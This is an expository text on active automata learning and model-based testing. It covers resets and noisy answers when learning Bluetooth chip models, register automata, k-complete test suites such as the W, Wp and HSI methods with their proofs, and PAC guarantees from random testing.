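Every query must start in the same state, so AALpy runs one user-defined routine before each query and another after it. In the Bluetooth setup, the routine before the query sends a scan request and checks that the chip is announcing itself as available, as an unconnected chip should. If this fails, the routine tries again, and learning stops after 20 failures in a row. The routine after the query ends the connection.

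These retries made up much of the work. For the CC2650 chip, whose connection model has only five states, the learner needed 405 queries and the tester 59, and the setup recorded 526 connection errors during these queries. On two other chips, a scan request didn't always end an existing connection. For these chips, the researchers removed scan and connection requests from the alphabet and used the state just after connecting as the initial state, so the two models don't cover how a connection begins.

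A reset can also appear to work without fully restoring the system's initial state. On the CC2640R2, one query ended with a request for the chip's list of features. The chip answered this request properly early in learning, but later it never did so again for the same query. Pferscher and Aichernig suspect that pairing requests in earlier queries had changed something inside the chip that the reset didn't undo. If so, the answer to a query depended on all the queries before it, which a model that starts every query from the same state can't describe. Learning succeeded when they removed any one of the pairing request, the length request or the feature request from the alphabet, giving models of 6, 11 and 11 states respectively, but none of these models covers the combination of requests that caused the problem.

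Sometimes the only way to reset a device is to switch it off and on again. While the pairing procedure was being learned, the CC2650 chip stopped responding after one sequence containing an unexpected encrypted message. Finding this real fault was useful, but somebody had to restart the chip by hand 11 times, and learning a ten-state model took more than five hours.

Rivest and Schapire developed a way to learn without resets. Pferscher and Aichernig point out that this method wouldn't solve their problem, because a lost packet could leave the learner mistaken about which state the chip is in. For software, the learner can also save a snapshot of the running program and return to it later, instead of resetting the program and repeating the inputs that led to that state. Vaandrager cites experiments in which this made learning 1.7 times faster.

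A cache reduces the number of queries that the system has to run. It usually stores the answers in an observation tree like that of L#. Ferreira, Henry and colleagues (2023) observe in *Conflict-Aware Active Automata Learning* that experimenters use caches routinely but rarely discuss them. A cache can also expose contradictions. If a new sequence begins with inputs that are already in the tree but the system gives different outputs for them, then something has varied between the two runs. But because the cache never runs the same query twice, it can hide an unstable answer if no later sequence passes through it.

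### When the same query gets different answers

In a wireless protocol, packets can arrive late or not at all. If a chip misses one message, it may reject the next, which changes the outputs for the rest of the query. A single wrong answer can make the learner treat one state as two (see the previous section).

The simplest remedy is to wait longer. One of the Bluetooth chips, the nRF52832, needed more time to respond, so the researchers had the radio listen for answers up to 30 times instead of 20. The connection models of the nRF52832 and the CC2650 both have five states and took 405 queries to learn, but learning took 126 minutes for the nRF52832 and 24 for the CC2650.

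Coarser outputs also help. The mapper lists packets in alphabetical order so that the same packets produce the same symbol whichever arrives first. For the same reason, it translates two valid replies to a scan request into one symbol. The model therefore won't show the difference between those replies, even if it matters.

The third remedy is to repeat a query and keep the most frequent output. Repeating every query 20 times would make learning take about 20 times as long, so Pferscher and Aichernig collected 20 outputs only when a query's answer contradicted the cache. Excluding the CC2640R2, they recorded at most five varying outputs per chip for the connection procedure. Pairing was far less stable, with 133 varying outputs on one chip.

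Ferreira and colleagues tested voting against their own framework, CEAL, on 36 models of real systems with 4 to 66 states. They simulated noise by replacing each input or output symbol, with a fixed probability, with a random one. Voting, the standard approach, repeats every query until at least 80% of the answers agree or a maximum number of repetitions is reached, then uses the most common answer. The largest setting allowed 20 to 30 repetitions. CEAL lets some wrong answers through and corrects them later. It stores all answers outside the learner. When a new answer contradicts an old one, CEAL replaces the old answer and restarts the learner, which rebuilds its hypothesis from the stored answers without running those queries again. At the end, CEAL returns the hypothesis that came up most often, which is not necessarily the last one.

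Over all experiments, voting led to a correct model in 79.5% of runs and CEAL in 95.5%. The average hides large differences between systems. These are the success rates with noise on the inputs, using the best settings for each approach:

| Noise per symbol | Dutch bank card, voting | Dutch bank card, CEAL | GnuTLS server, voting | GnuTLS server, CEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
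| 0.05 | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At the lowest noise level, voting needed fewer tests than the other method for the bank card, about 18,000 against 24,000. At the highest level, each symbol has a 0.1 probability of being changed, so only about 35% of ten-symbol sequences get through unchanged. The paper's graphs label the same levels as percentages, but a noise level of 0.1% can hardly be right, since 20 repetitions would then almost never produce a wrong majority.

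The noise in these experiments was independent from one run to the next, which is the best case for repetition. Khmelnitsky (2022), in *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, studied errors that are part of the device. The same query then always gets the same wrong answer, so voting doesn't help. When the errors were random, the learned DFA was very often closer to the original machine than the noisy device was, so learning removed some of the noise. When the errors were structured, learning did badly. A later version of the study, *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023), reports that the result was then closer to the noisy device than to the original. A learner cannot distinguish a regular error from regular behaviour, including an error caused by a bug in the mapper. If the mapper always garbles one type of message in the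 same way, the model will show the system's response to the garbled message as its response to the correct one.

Another option is to learn a model that includes the variation. AALpy can learn nondeterministic machines in which an input may have several outputs, as long as the state, the input and the observed output together determine the next state. Pferscher and Aichernig had already done this for another protocol and suggest it for Bluetooth.

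### Refining the alphabet automatically

Varying answers can also mean that the mapper is too coarse. Vaandrager illustrates this with a queue that holds at most two values, with no duplicates. The input *Push* adds a value and returns OK, or returns KO if the queue is full or already contains the value. *Pop* removes the oldest value and returns it as *Out*, or returns KO if the queue is empty.

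Suppose the alphabet has only *Push* and *Pop*, without values, and the mapper picks a value for each *Push*. The learner sends *Push Push Pop Pop*. If the two values differ, the outputs are OK, OK, Out, Out. If they are equal, the queue rejects the second *Push*, and the outputs are OK, KO, Out, KO. (Vaandrager's text gives slightly different outputs, but the ones here follow from the automaton he draws.) The learner can therefore get two different answers to the same query, because the symbol *Push* covers two inputs that the queue treats differently.

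Tomte, a tool from Vaandrager's group, uses this as a signal. It starts with a mapper that ignores all data values. When the answers to an abstract query vary, it analyses the runs and finds that the answers depend on whether the second value equals the first. It then splits the symbol into two, one for pushing the same value again and one for pushing a different value. With the new alphabet, each of these sequences has only one answer. The new mapper has to remember the first value so that it can choose an equal or different one.

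LearnLib includes a related method called automated alphabet abstraction refinement. It groups inputs that seem to have the same effect and adds another input to the learning process only when that input turns out to behave differently. Frohme and colleagues note that this requires the inputs to fall into finitely many such groups.

Refinement starts only if the learner observes the variation. If the mapper picks values at random from 1,000 possibilities, two consecutive pushes will have equal values about once in 1,000 attempts. If it always picks a new value, this never happens, and the learner will settle on a model of an ordinary queue. Voting, the usual remedy for noise, can hide the evidence that refinement needs. In a vote among 20 runs with random values, OK, OK, Out, Out would win practically every time, and the setup would discard any run that showed the mapper was too coarse. It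 is hard to tell from the outputs alone whether the problem is noise or a coarse mapper, and an incomplete reset, as on the CC2640R2, looks much the same.

### Register automata

Instead of hiding data values in the mapper, we can put them into the model. A *register automaton* has finitely many states, usually called locations, and a few registers that store values. Its transitions can have conditions, or guards, that compare an incoming value with the stored ones. Vaandrager's queue needs three locations and two registers, $v$ and $w$:

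| Location | *Push(d)* | *Pop* |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | OK, store $d$ in $v$, go to "one value" | KO |
| One value | if $d = v$: KO; if $d \neq v$: OK, store $d$ in $w$, go to "full" | return $v$, go to "empty" |
| Full | KO | return $v$, move $w$ to $v$, go to "one value" |

This table is correct for any number of different values, but an ordinary Mealy machine needs a separate state for every possible content of the queue. With $N$ values there is one empty queue, $N$ queues with one value and $N(N-1)$ with two, for a total of $N^2 + 1$ states. That is 101 states for ten values and over a million for 1,000.

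The learner needs more tests to find out whether a value has to be stored, because it must try later values that are equal to it and others that are not. In *Leveraging Restrictions to Optimize Register Automata Learning*, Fiterău-Broștean, Jonsson and colleagues (2026) report that after a history with one value, a single further message needs two tests, since its value is either the old one or new, and two further messages need five. After a history with three different values, two further messages need 17 tests, and the number grows exponentially with the number of messages added. Their new algorithm records which equalities separated two locations before and tries those first, so it can usually tell two locations apart with one test. The algorithm is part of RALib, a library built on LearnLib. On examples that included five server implementations of the security protocol DTLS, it needed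 significantly fewer tests than the two earlier algorithms.

Writing a mapper by hand requires the user to already understand how the system handles its data, and register automata remove that requirement. But the new algorithm covers only guards that test whether two values are equal. RALib has some support for other relations, such as "less than" and "the next number after", which protocols with sequence numbers need. Neither can handle checksums or encryption, so somebody still has to write a mapper for messages that contain them.

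## Test suites that guarantee equivalence up to a size bound

Conformance testing can begin once a mapper and a reset are in place. One failed test refutes the hypothesis, but what we can conclude from passing tests depends on our assumptions about the system.

### Why no finite test suite is enough

A *test suite* is a finite set of input sequences, each run from a reset. For any suite, we can build a faulty machine that passes every test. Let $N$ be the length of the longest test, and take $N+1$ copies of the hypothesis, numbered 0 to $N$. The machine starts in copy 0. Before copy $N$, each input produces the output that the hypothesis predicts and leads to the state that the hypothesis would reach, but in the next copy. In copy $N$, every output is wrong. The machine's first $N$ outputs are therefore right and the next one is wrong, so no test is long enough to reveal the fault. If we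 add longer tests, the same construction works with more copies.

Vaandrager and Melse (2024) start from this argument in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. For the same reason, Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, assume an upper bound on the system's number of states, as does most of the literature. In 1956, Moore posed the problem of testing a black box against a known machine.

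A bound on the number of states leaves only finitely many machines to distinguish from the hypothesis. The counter has two inputs and three outputs. A three-state machine over these symbols has six transitions, each with three possible targets and three possible outputs, so there are $9^6 = 531{,}441$ such machines. Each one that isn't equivalent to the hypothesis differs from it on at least one input sequence, so a suite with one such sequence per machine would detect them all. Much smaller suites can also detect them all. For the one-state hypothesis that the learner first proposed for the counter, 15 tests are enough.

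A suite is *k-complete* if it exposes every wrong hypothesis, provided the system has at most $k$ more states than the hypothesis. Much of the older literature instead calls a suite *m-complete* if it exposes every wrong hypothesis for systems with at most $m$ states in total. If the hypothesis has $n$ states, then $m = n + k$.

### The W-method

M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and T. S. Chow in 1978 independently found a systematic way to construct such suites, now known as the W-method. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2024), in *Small Test Suites for Active Automata Learning*, describe its tests as having three parts:

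- an *access sequence*, which leads to a chosen state of the hypothesis. The set $P$ contains one for each state, including the empty sequence $\varepsilon$ for the initial state.
- a middle part, consisting of any sequence of at most $k+1$ inputs.
- a *distinguishing word* from a set $W$. For any two states of the hypothesis, $W$ contains a word that produces different outputs from them.

The suite contains every combination of the three:

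$$T = P \cdot I^{\leq k+1} \cdot W$$

Here $I^{\leq k+1}$ is the set of all input sequences of length 0 to $k+1$, and the dots denote concatenation. Papers differ in how they count, but below, $k$ is always the number of extra states, and the middle part has up to $k+1$ inputs. With $k = 0$, the tester assumes that the system has no more states than the hypothesis, and the middle part still has up to one input.

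The one-state hypothesis for the counter predicts A for every *a* and B for every *b*. Its only access sequence is $\varepsilon$. It has no pair of states to distinguish, so any non-empty $W$ works, and we choose $W = \{a\}$.

| $k$ | Middle parts | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $\varepsilon$, *a*, *b* | *a*, *aa*, *ba* | all outputs as predicted |
| 1 | the same and *aa*, *ab*, *ba*, *bb* | the same and *aaa*, *aba*, *baa*, *bba* | *bba* gives BBC instead of BBA |

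With $k = 0$, the three tests miss the error. With $k = 1$, there are seven tests, and *bba* finds it. The guarantee for $k = 1$ covers at most one extra state, and the counter has two more states than the hypothesis, so finding the error was partly luck. With the equally valid choice $W = \{b\}$, all seven tests would have ended in *b*, none would have sent an *a* after *bb*, and the wrong hypothesis would have passed. With $k = 2$, the suite has 15 tests and finds the error with either choice of $W$.

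The correct three-state hypothesis has access sequences $\varepsilon$, *b* and *bb*, and $W = \{a, ba\}$ separates its states. For $k = 0$ the formula yields 11 different sequences. Three of them are prefixes of others, so the tester doesn't need to run them separately. The remaining eight are *aa*, *aba*, *baa*, *baba*, *bbaa*, *bbaba*, *bbba* and *bbbba*. Any machine with at most three states that passes these eight tests is equivalent to the counter.

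Suppose the real system has a fourth state. If *b* arrives when the count is 2, the system moves to this extra state, which responds to the next input with the usual output. But an *a* from there leads to count 0 instead of count 1, and a *b* leads back to the normal state for count 2. This machine passes all eight tests. Only *bbba* includes an *a* sent from the extra state, and it ends before the wrong count can change an output. The suite for $k = 1$ has 16 tests, including *bbbaba*, which consists of the access sequence *bb*, the middle part *ba* and the distinguishing word *ba*. On this test the faulty machine ends with A instead of C.

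### Why the suite works

The proof of k-completeness has two steps, and Kruger and colleagues give a version of it. Suppose the hypothesis has $n$ states, no two of them equivalent, and the system has at most $n + k$ states and passes every test in the suite. We must show that the hypothesis and the system agree on all sequences, including those outside the suite.

The first step shows that the tests reach every state of the system. The suite includes each access sequence followed by each word in $W$. In the hypothesis, the $n$ access sequences lead to $n$ different states, and the words in $W$ produce different outputs from any two of them. The system gave the same outputs, so its access sequences also lead to $n$ different states, which leaves at most $k$ others. Among all routes from these $n$ states to a given one of the others, a shortest route never returns to the $n$ states, since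 the part after the return would be a shorter route. It also never visits a state twice, so each input leads to a different one of the remaining states, and the route has at most $k$ inputs. Every state of the system can therefore be reached by an access sequence followed by at most $k$ inputs. We write $L$ for the set of all such sequences.

The second step confirms the transitions. For each sequence $u$ in $L$, we pair the state the hypothesis reaches after $u$ with the state the system reaches after $u$. For each next input $i$, the suite contains $ui$ followed by each word in $W$, because $ui$ has at most $k+1$ inputs after its access sequence. This is why the middle part has to be one input longer than $k$. The tests show directly that both machines give the same output for $i$.

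It remains to show that the two machines move to states that also form a pair. By the first step, some sequence $v$ in $L$ leads the system to the same state as $ui$. From this state, the system's outputs for the words in $W$ match those of the hypothesis both after $ui$ and after $v$, so the hypothesis gives the same outputs for these words after either sequence. Since $W$ separates any two different states of the hypothesis, $ui$ and $v$ also lead the hypothesis to the same state. The two machines have therefore moved to the pair that belongs to $v$.

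The initial states form a pair, since $\varepsilon$ is in $L$. Each further input produces equal outputs and leads to another pair, so the machines agree on sequences of any length.

### How fast the suite grows

The middle part determines how large the suite becomes. These are the numbers of middle sequences for alphabets of different sizes:

| Extra states $k$ | 2 inputs | 10 inputs | 77 inputs |
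|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 11 | 78 |
| 1 | 7 | 111 | 6,007 |
| 2 | 15 | 1,111 | 462,540 |
| 3 | 31 | 11,111 | 35,615,581 |

We have to multiply these by the numbers of access sequences and distinguishing words, although overlaps between the tests reduce the total somewhat. In a coffee machine that Kruger and colleagues use as an example, the hypothesis has two states, four inputs and one distinguishing word. With $k = 2$ there are 85 middle sequences and so 170 combinations. Only 149 of these are different, and 112 remain after we drop those that are beginnings of others. (Two of the inputs never do anything in this hypothesis, and leaving them out of the middle part cuts the suite to 12 tests, at the cost of a further assumption.)

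The last column uses roughly the same alphabet size as the industrial controller with 3,410 states that was too large for the L# prototype. If a machine of this size needs only one distinguishing word per test and the tester runs 1,000 tests a second, the suite takes less than six hours for $k = 1$, about 18 days for $k = 2$ and nearly four years for $k = 3$. When the system is slow, testing becomes impractical for much smaller models. The CC2650 Bluetooth chip needed about 3.5 seconds per query. At that rate, its five-state connection model with nine inputs would take more than three hours to test for $k = 2$ and more than a day for $k = 3$.

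No other way of choosing tests can avoid this growth. Pick any state $q$ of the hypothesis and any sequence of $k+1$ inputs. With $k$ extra states, we can build a machine that follows the hypothesis everywhere except when exactly this sequence arrives in $q$, in which case the last output is wrong. The extra states record how much of the sequence has arrived so far, as in a combination lock. A suite that never sends this sequence from $q$ can't expose this machine. So a k-complete suite must send every sequence of $k+1$ inputs from every state. There are $n|I|^{k+1}$ combinations of state and sequence, where $|I|$ is the number of inputs, and each position in a test can be the start of only one of them. The whole suite therefore contains at least

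$$n \cdot |I|^{k+1}$$

inputs.

This bound also applies to experiments that don't use a k-complete suite. For the Windows 8 TCP server, with 38 states and 13 inputs, L# sent about 535,000 inputs on average in learning and testing combined. With $k = 3$ the bound is $38 \cdot 13^4 = 1{,}085{,}318$. An average run falls below this, so some machine with 41 states would have given the same answers without being equivalent to the learned model. Nothing suggests that the real server is such a machine, but the answers alone can't rule it out.

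The number of states in the hypothesis is much less of a problem, because the suite's total length is polynomial in $n$ for any fixed $k$. According to Lee and Yannakakis, $W$ never needs more than $n - 1$ words of at most $n - 1$ inputs each, so for $k = 0$ the total length grows at most in proportion to $|I|n^3$. Vasilevskii found machines for which no suite can be shorter by more than a constant factor.

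These figures assume a reliable reset. Without one, the tester has to send a single long sequence and work out the system's state along the way. F. C. Hennie showed in 1964 how to construct such a sequence for any machine in which every state can reach every other, but the sequence can be exponentially long even when $k = 0$. Lee and Yannakakis describe a randomised construction that, with high probability, produces a polynomial-length sequence with full coverage.

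### Wp, HSI and adaptive distinguishing sequences

Later methods reduce the number of tests mainly by using fewer distinguishing words at the end. The W-method sends every word in $W$ after every middle sequence, but the hypothesis already predicts which state the system should be in by then. Confirming that state requires only the words that separate it from the others, which are called its *state identifier*. In the counter, the word *a* identifies $q_2$, since only $q_2$ outputs C in response, and *ba* identifies $q_0$, since the output ends in A only when the word is sent from $q_0$. Only $q_1$ needs both words.

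The Wp-method uses the full set $W$ after middle parts of up to $k$ inputs, to establish which states the system has. After the longest middle parts, which are the most numerous, it uses only the identifier of the predicted state. For the three-state counter with $k = 0$, this reduces the suite from eight tests with 30 inputs to five tests with 20 inputs: *aba*, *baba*, *bbaa*, *bbaba* and *bbba*.

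The HSI-method uses identifiers everywhere, so the identifiers of any two states must share a word that separates them. The identifiers above fail this condition for $q_0$ and $q_2$. A faulty system could have a state that outputs C for *a* but BA for *ba*. This state would pass the checks for both $q_2$ and $q_0$, so a tester could mistake one state for two. If we add *ba* to the identifier of $q_2$, the two checks share a separating word and no state can pass both. The suite then has six tests with 25 inputs. For larger machines, either method may give the smaller suite.

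Ideally each identifier has only one word. Lee and Yannakakis explain that this is possible exactly when the machine has an *adaptive distinguishing sequence*, an experiment that identifies the current state by choosing each input based on the outputs so far, as in the adaptive version of L#. The ADS-method uses these sequences, but some machines, including the counter, don't have one. Yannakakis (2006) gives an efficient test for whether a machine has one, and the sequence never has to be longer than about $n^2$ inputs. If the inputs have to be fixed in advance, the shortest sequence that identifies the state can be exponentially long.

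At best, these methods reduce the number of distinguishing words after a middle sequence from at most $n - 1$ to one, which could be a large reduction for a machine with 50 states. But they still send every sequence of $k+1$ inputs from every state, as any k-complete suite must, so the suite still grows exponentially with $k$. With 77 inputs, going from $k = 1$ to $k = 2$ makes the suite 77 times larger with any of these methods.

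Some shortcuts lose the guarantee. A test that takes every transition once checks the outputs but not the states that the transitions lead to. Lee and Yannakakis describe an improvement in which the tester follows each transition with a sequence whose output is unique to the expected state. This detects more faults but still doesn't guarantee equivalence, because a faulty system may have another state that gives the same output, even if that output is unique in the hypothesis. A variant called UIOv also checks for this, and Vaandrager and Melse treat it as a special case of Wp.

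### What a suite covers

A *fault domain* is the set of machines that the tester considers possible. A suite is complete for a fault domain if every machine in the domain that passes the suite is equivalent to the hypothesis. A suite is k-complete if it is complete for the set of all machines with at most $n + k$ states.

A bound on the number of extra states is an odd assumption to make about real software. Vaandrager and Melse point out that every additional Boolean variable in a program can double the number of states. Adding one yes/no flag to a system with 55 states could therefore add another 55, and a test suite for $k = 55$ extra states would be too large to be practical. Hennie noticed the exponential growth in 1964 and wrote that practical tests for appreciably larger machines would need further work.

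Vaandrager and Melse limit how far away the extra states are instead of how many there are. They observe that the W-method's guarantee also holds if every state of the system is reachable by an access sequence followed by at most $k$ inputs. The proof above uses the limit on the number of states only in the first step, to establish this fact, so if we assume the fact instead, the second step still works. They call a suite *k-A-complete* if it is complete for all such machines, where $A$ is the set of access sequences, called $P$ above. Their definition also includes every machine in which two access sequences lead to equivalent states, however large the machine is, because the distinguishing words will detect it. With these machines included, every k-A-complete suite is also k-complete.

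The same tests therefore guarantee much more than their inventors claimed. Vaandrager and Melse give the example of a 55-state, 13-input model learned from a TCP server in the FreeBSD operating system. A suite with $k = 2$ covers all systems with up to 57 states. It also covers every system whose states can all be reached by an access sequence followed by at most two inputs, and such a system can have up to 9,309 states.

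This helps with the yes/no flag if one particular input sets the flag in any state and changes nothing else. Every new state is then one input away from an old one, so $k = 1$ is enough even though the number of states has doubled. But if the program can set the flag only in its initial state, some new states may be many inputs away from any old one, and a suite with a small $k$ may miss them. A chain of three extra states, each reachable only through the one before, can also fall outside the guarantee for $k = 2$, even though the system then has only 58 states.

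Vaandrager and Melse prove k-A-completeness for the Wp-method and the HSI-method, and so also for their special cases, which include the W-method and the ADS-method. Three methods that produce leaner suites, called H, SPY and SPYH, don't always have this property. One counterexample is a turnstile with two states, locked and unlocked, and two inputs, *c* for inserting a coin and *p* for pushing the bar. For $k = 1$, the W-method needs six tests:

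- *ppp*, *pcp*, *cppp*, *cpcp*, *ccpp* and *cccp*.

The SPYH-method needs only five tests, because *pcpcp* replaces both *pcp* and *cpcp*. Pushing the bar of a locked turnstile should change nothing, so sending *cpcp* after a push should have the same effect as sending it at the start. Vaandrager and Melse construct a faulty turnstile with five states in which a push leads to a different state. It passes all five tests but fails on *cpcp*. Replacing the two tests is safe if the system has at most three states, but not if we only know that its extra states are close to the access sequences.

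No one yet knows how often real faults fall within the new fault domains for small $k$. Vaandrager and Melse mention one related experiment, in which Hübner and colleagues inserted bugs into software for an airbag controller and a speed monitor. W-method and Wp-method suites found significantly more faults than conventional random testing, even among systems outside the domain the suites were designed for. Nobody has yet checked how many of those systems the new domains would include.

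A tester who knows more about the system can also shrink the fault domain and run fewer tests. The error-aware learner of Kruger and colleagues stops exploring at the first error. They prove that a tester can likewise end each test at the first predicted error without losing completeness, as long as errors in the real system are followed only by more errors. In a toy version of the TLS protocol for encrypted connections, this shortens all seven tests to one or two inputs. If the tester also knows exactly which sequences cause errors, only one two-input test remains. But the shortened tests may miss a fault in a system that recovers from an error and then misbehaves, because such a system is outside this fault domain.

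### Beyond deterministic machines

The proof relies on each sequence leading to exactly one state. In *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026) extend the W-method to other kinds of machine, including *nondeterministic* automata, in which an input can lead to several states at once. Such an automaton accepts a sequence if at least one possible run ends in an accepting state. Like Vaandrager and Melse, Kocsis and colleagues define the fault domain by which states the access sequences reach instead of by size.

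Kocsis and colleagues give the example of an automaton that accepts a sequence of *a*s and *b*s if the third symbol from the end is an *a*. A nondeterministic automaton needs four states for this, but a DFA needs eight because its state has to record the last three symbols. Each DFA state corresponds to one of the eight sets of states that the nondeterministic automaton could be in after reading a sequence. The ordinary W-method would need an access sequence for each set. Their method needs only four access sequences ($\varepsilon$, *a*, *ab* and *abb*), because each set is a union of sets that these four reach. With four distinguishing words and $k = 0$, the suite has 24 different sequences.

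If the deciding symbol is $n + 1$ places from the end, the size of the new suite grows with $n^2$, while the number of states in the DFA, and therefore the size of the ordinary suite, grows with $2^n$. For $n = 10$, the new method produces at most 432 sequences, while the W-method applied to the DFA can produce more than 67,000.

The two suites give different guarantees, however. The small suite for $n = 2$ covers nondeterministic automata in which every reachable set of states is a union of sets reached by the four access sequences. The only DFAs it covers have at most four states. The suite for the eight-state DFA covers larger deterministic machines but no nondeterministic ones. A tester has to decide which kind of system is more plausible before choosing a suite, just as they do before choosing $k$.

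Kocsis and colleagues also treat *weighted* automata, which assign each sequence a number instead of accepting or rejecting it. For these automata, the access sequences need to reach only enough states to produce the others by adding, subtracting and multiplying by whole numbers. The paper's example again needs 24 sequences. So far the framework covers only the W-method, not the Wp and HSI variants, which need fewer tests. In principle it also applies to probabilistic automata, but the suites then require each test's exact output probabilities. A tester can only estimate these by running the test many times, so Kocsis and colleagues say more work is needed.

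### The bound is an assumption

Black-box testing cannot check whether $k$ is large enough. To show that the system has at most $n + k$ states, the tester would have to rule out every larger machine that passes the tests, but the construction with copies of the hypothesis shows that one always exists. Raising $k$ doesn't help, because the same construction works against the larger suite. Testing cannot check the newer assumption about how far away the extra states are either, because the outputs may not reveal a state that lies further away than the tests go.

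A limit on the number of states can come only from knowledge of how the system works. A chip with one kilobyte of memory has at most $2^{8192}$ states, but that limit is too large to be useful for testing. An engineer who knows the protocol may have good reason to expect only a few extra states, though the conclusion then depends on that knowledge as much as on the tests. Often the tester instead picks the largest $k$ for which the suite will finish in the available time, or runs a random selection from a suite that is too large to finish.

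If a system passes a k-complete suite, and its answers were correct and repeatable, then either it is equivalent to the hypothesis or it has more than $n + k$ states. This conclusion requires no assumption about the system's size. For the three-state counter and the eight tests of the W-method, a pass means that the system is equivalent to the counter or has at least four states. With a k-A-complete suite, a system that passes without being equivalent must also have a state that no access sequence followed by $k$ inputs can reach. Passing the tests does not show whether the system is equivalent to the hypothesis, or how likely that is.

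## Random sampling and the guarantee it gives

By choosing test sequences at random, a tester can get a probabilistic guarantee without assuming anything about the size of the system. If the hypothesis predicts the right outputs for enough of these sequences, it is unlikely to be wrong on more than a small share of sequences drawn in the same way. Knobe and Knobe used random tests to learn grammars in 1976. Angluin later proposed them as a practical substitute for equivalence queries and worked out how many are enough for the guarantee.

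### How many tests to run

The user makes three choices before learning starts:

- a probability distribution $D$ over input sequences, from which the tester draws the tests
- an error rate $\varepsilon$, the largest amount of disagreement the user will tolerate
- a failure probability $\delta$, the acceptable risk of ending up with a worse hypothesis than that

The disagreement between a hypothesis $H$ and the system $S$ is the total probability of the sequences on which their outputs differ:

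$$d(H, S) = \sum_{\sigma:\, A_H(\sigma) \neq A_S(\sigma)} D(\sigma)$$

This is also the chance that a single random test is a counterexample. At check number $i$, counting from 0, the tester draws

$$q_i = \left\lceil \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + (i+1)\ln 2\right)\right\rceil$$

sequences and runs them on the system. If the outputs ever differ from the prediction, the learner has a counterexample and continues as usual. If they never differ, the procedure ends and returns the hypothesis.

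| $\varepsilon$ | $\delta$ | Tests at the first check | Tests at the tenth check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 530 | 1,154 |
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 1,451 | 2,075 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 5,299 | 11,537 |

Making $\delta$ very small requires few extra tests, but dividing $\varepsilon$ by ten multiplies the number of tests by ten. The formula doesn't depend on the size of the machine or the alphabet, although a larger machine usually needs more checks.

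### Why these numbers are enough

Suppose the disagreement is more than $\varepsilon$. Each random test then misses it with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$, so $q_i$ independent tests all miss it with probability less than

$$(1-\varepsilon)^{q_i} \leq e^{-\varepsilon q_i} \leq \frac{\delta}{2^{i+1}}.$$

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, a bad hypothesis passes the first check with probability below 0.005 and the second with probability below 0.0025.

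The learner may submit many bad hypotheses, and any of them could pass by luck. By the union bound, the probability that at least one bad hypothesis passes is no more than the sum of their individual probabilities of passing, which is at most $\delta/2 + \delta/4 + \delta/8 + \dots = \delta$, however many checks there are. If the tester ran 530 tests every time, the bound would rise by 0.005 with each check and reach 1 after 200 checks. The tester also has to draw new sequences for each check, because the learner has already fitted the hypothesis to the old answers and agreement with them is no evidence that it is right.

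*From Equivalence Queries to PAC Learning* (Yarullin and Obiedkov, 2020) proved that, instead of halving, $\delta$ can be divided into any positive shares that add up to no more than $\delta$, and that the number of tests then needs to grow only with the logarithm of $i$. For example, if check number $i$ gets the share $\delta/((i+1)(i+2))$, the tenth check needs 931 tests instead of 1,154, and the hundredth needs 1,383 instead of 7,392.

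### What a pass means

Before a run starts, the probability that its final hypothesis will have a disagreement greater than $\varepsilon$ is less than $\delta$. Leslie Valiant introduced this criterion, called *probably approximately correct* (PAC), in 1984. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) contrasts it with exact identification, which Angluin's learner achieves when a teacher answers its equivalence queries.

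With $\delta = 0.01$, the probability that a run ends with a bad hypothesis passing is at most 1%. That probability is taken over all runs, including those in which a bad hypothesis fails its check, so a hypothesis that has passed is not necessarily 99% likely to be good. If a learner submits only bad hypotheses, every pass is a mistake, even though passes are rare. The guarantee also does not cover disagreements smaller than $\varepsilon$. A hypothesis that is wrong on one random sequence in 1,000 has a 59% chance of passing 530 tests.

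The derivation doesn't assume that the system is a finite state machine. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* points out that the method works for any language for which one can decide whether a given sequence belongs to it. If the language isn't regular, the learner may go on finding counterexamples forever, so that study sets a maximum number of rounds. If the learner stops only because it has reached the maximum, its hypothesis has not passed a check and the guarantee doesn't apply. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (2026) uses the same schedule of tests for automata extracted from neural networks.

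*PAC Learning-Based Verification and Model Synthesis* (2015) applies the method to program verification. If a model checker proves that the learned model accepts no forbidden sequences, then the model and the program disagree on every forbidden sequence that the program accepts. So if the sequences on which they disagree have a total probability of at most $\varepsilon$, the forbidden sequences that the program accepts do too.

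### The combination lock

A system may behave exactly like the hypothesis except after one particular sequence of $n$ inputs. If the tester draws sequences of that length uniformly, each test has a $|I|^{-n}$ chance of finding the exception. For the 20-digit binary lock from the first section, that is about one in a million, so the hypothesis that rejects everything will pass 530 tests with probability 99.95%. The guarantee is still correct, because the disagreement is about 0.000001, far below 0.01.

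The tester needs about 727,000 tests for an even chance of finding the combination. At 1,000 tests a second, that takes 12 minutes. With 40 digits, it takes 24 years to get the same chance. A smaller $\varepsilon$ doesn't help much. With $\varepsilon = 2^{-20}$, the formula requires 5.6 million tests, over five times the number of possible combinations, so trying them all would be quicker.

Angluin used such locks to show how much easier approximate identification can be. Suppose the learner knows that exactly one sequence of $n$ binary digits opens the lock. Finding it can take $2^n - 1$ queries, but

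$$\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + n \ln 2\right)$$

random examples are enough to satisfy the PAC criterion. For 20 digits and $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.01$, that is 3,694 examples instead of over a million queries. If the right combination is among the examples, the learner returns it. Otherwise it returns any sequence that hasn't come up. Under the uniform distribution, the right combination is missing from the examples more than 99% of the time, so the learner nearly always returns one that doesn't open the lock. This still counts as approximately correct, because the two sequences on which the answer is wrong hardly ever occur.

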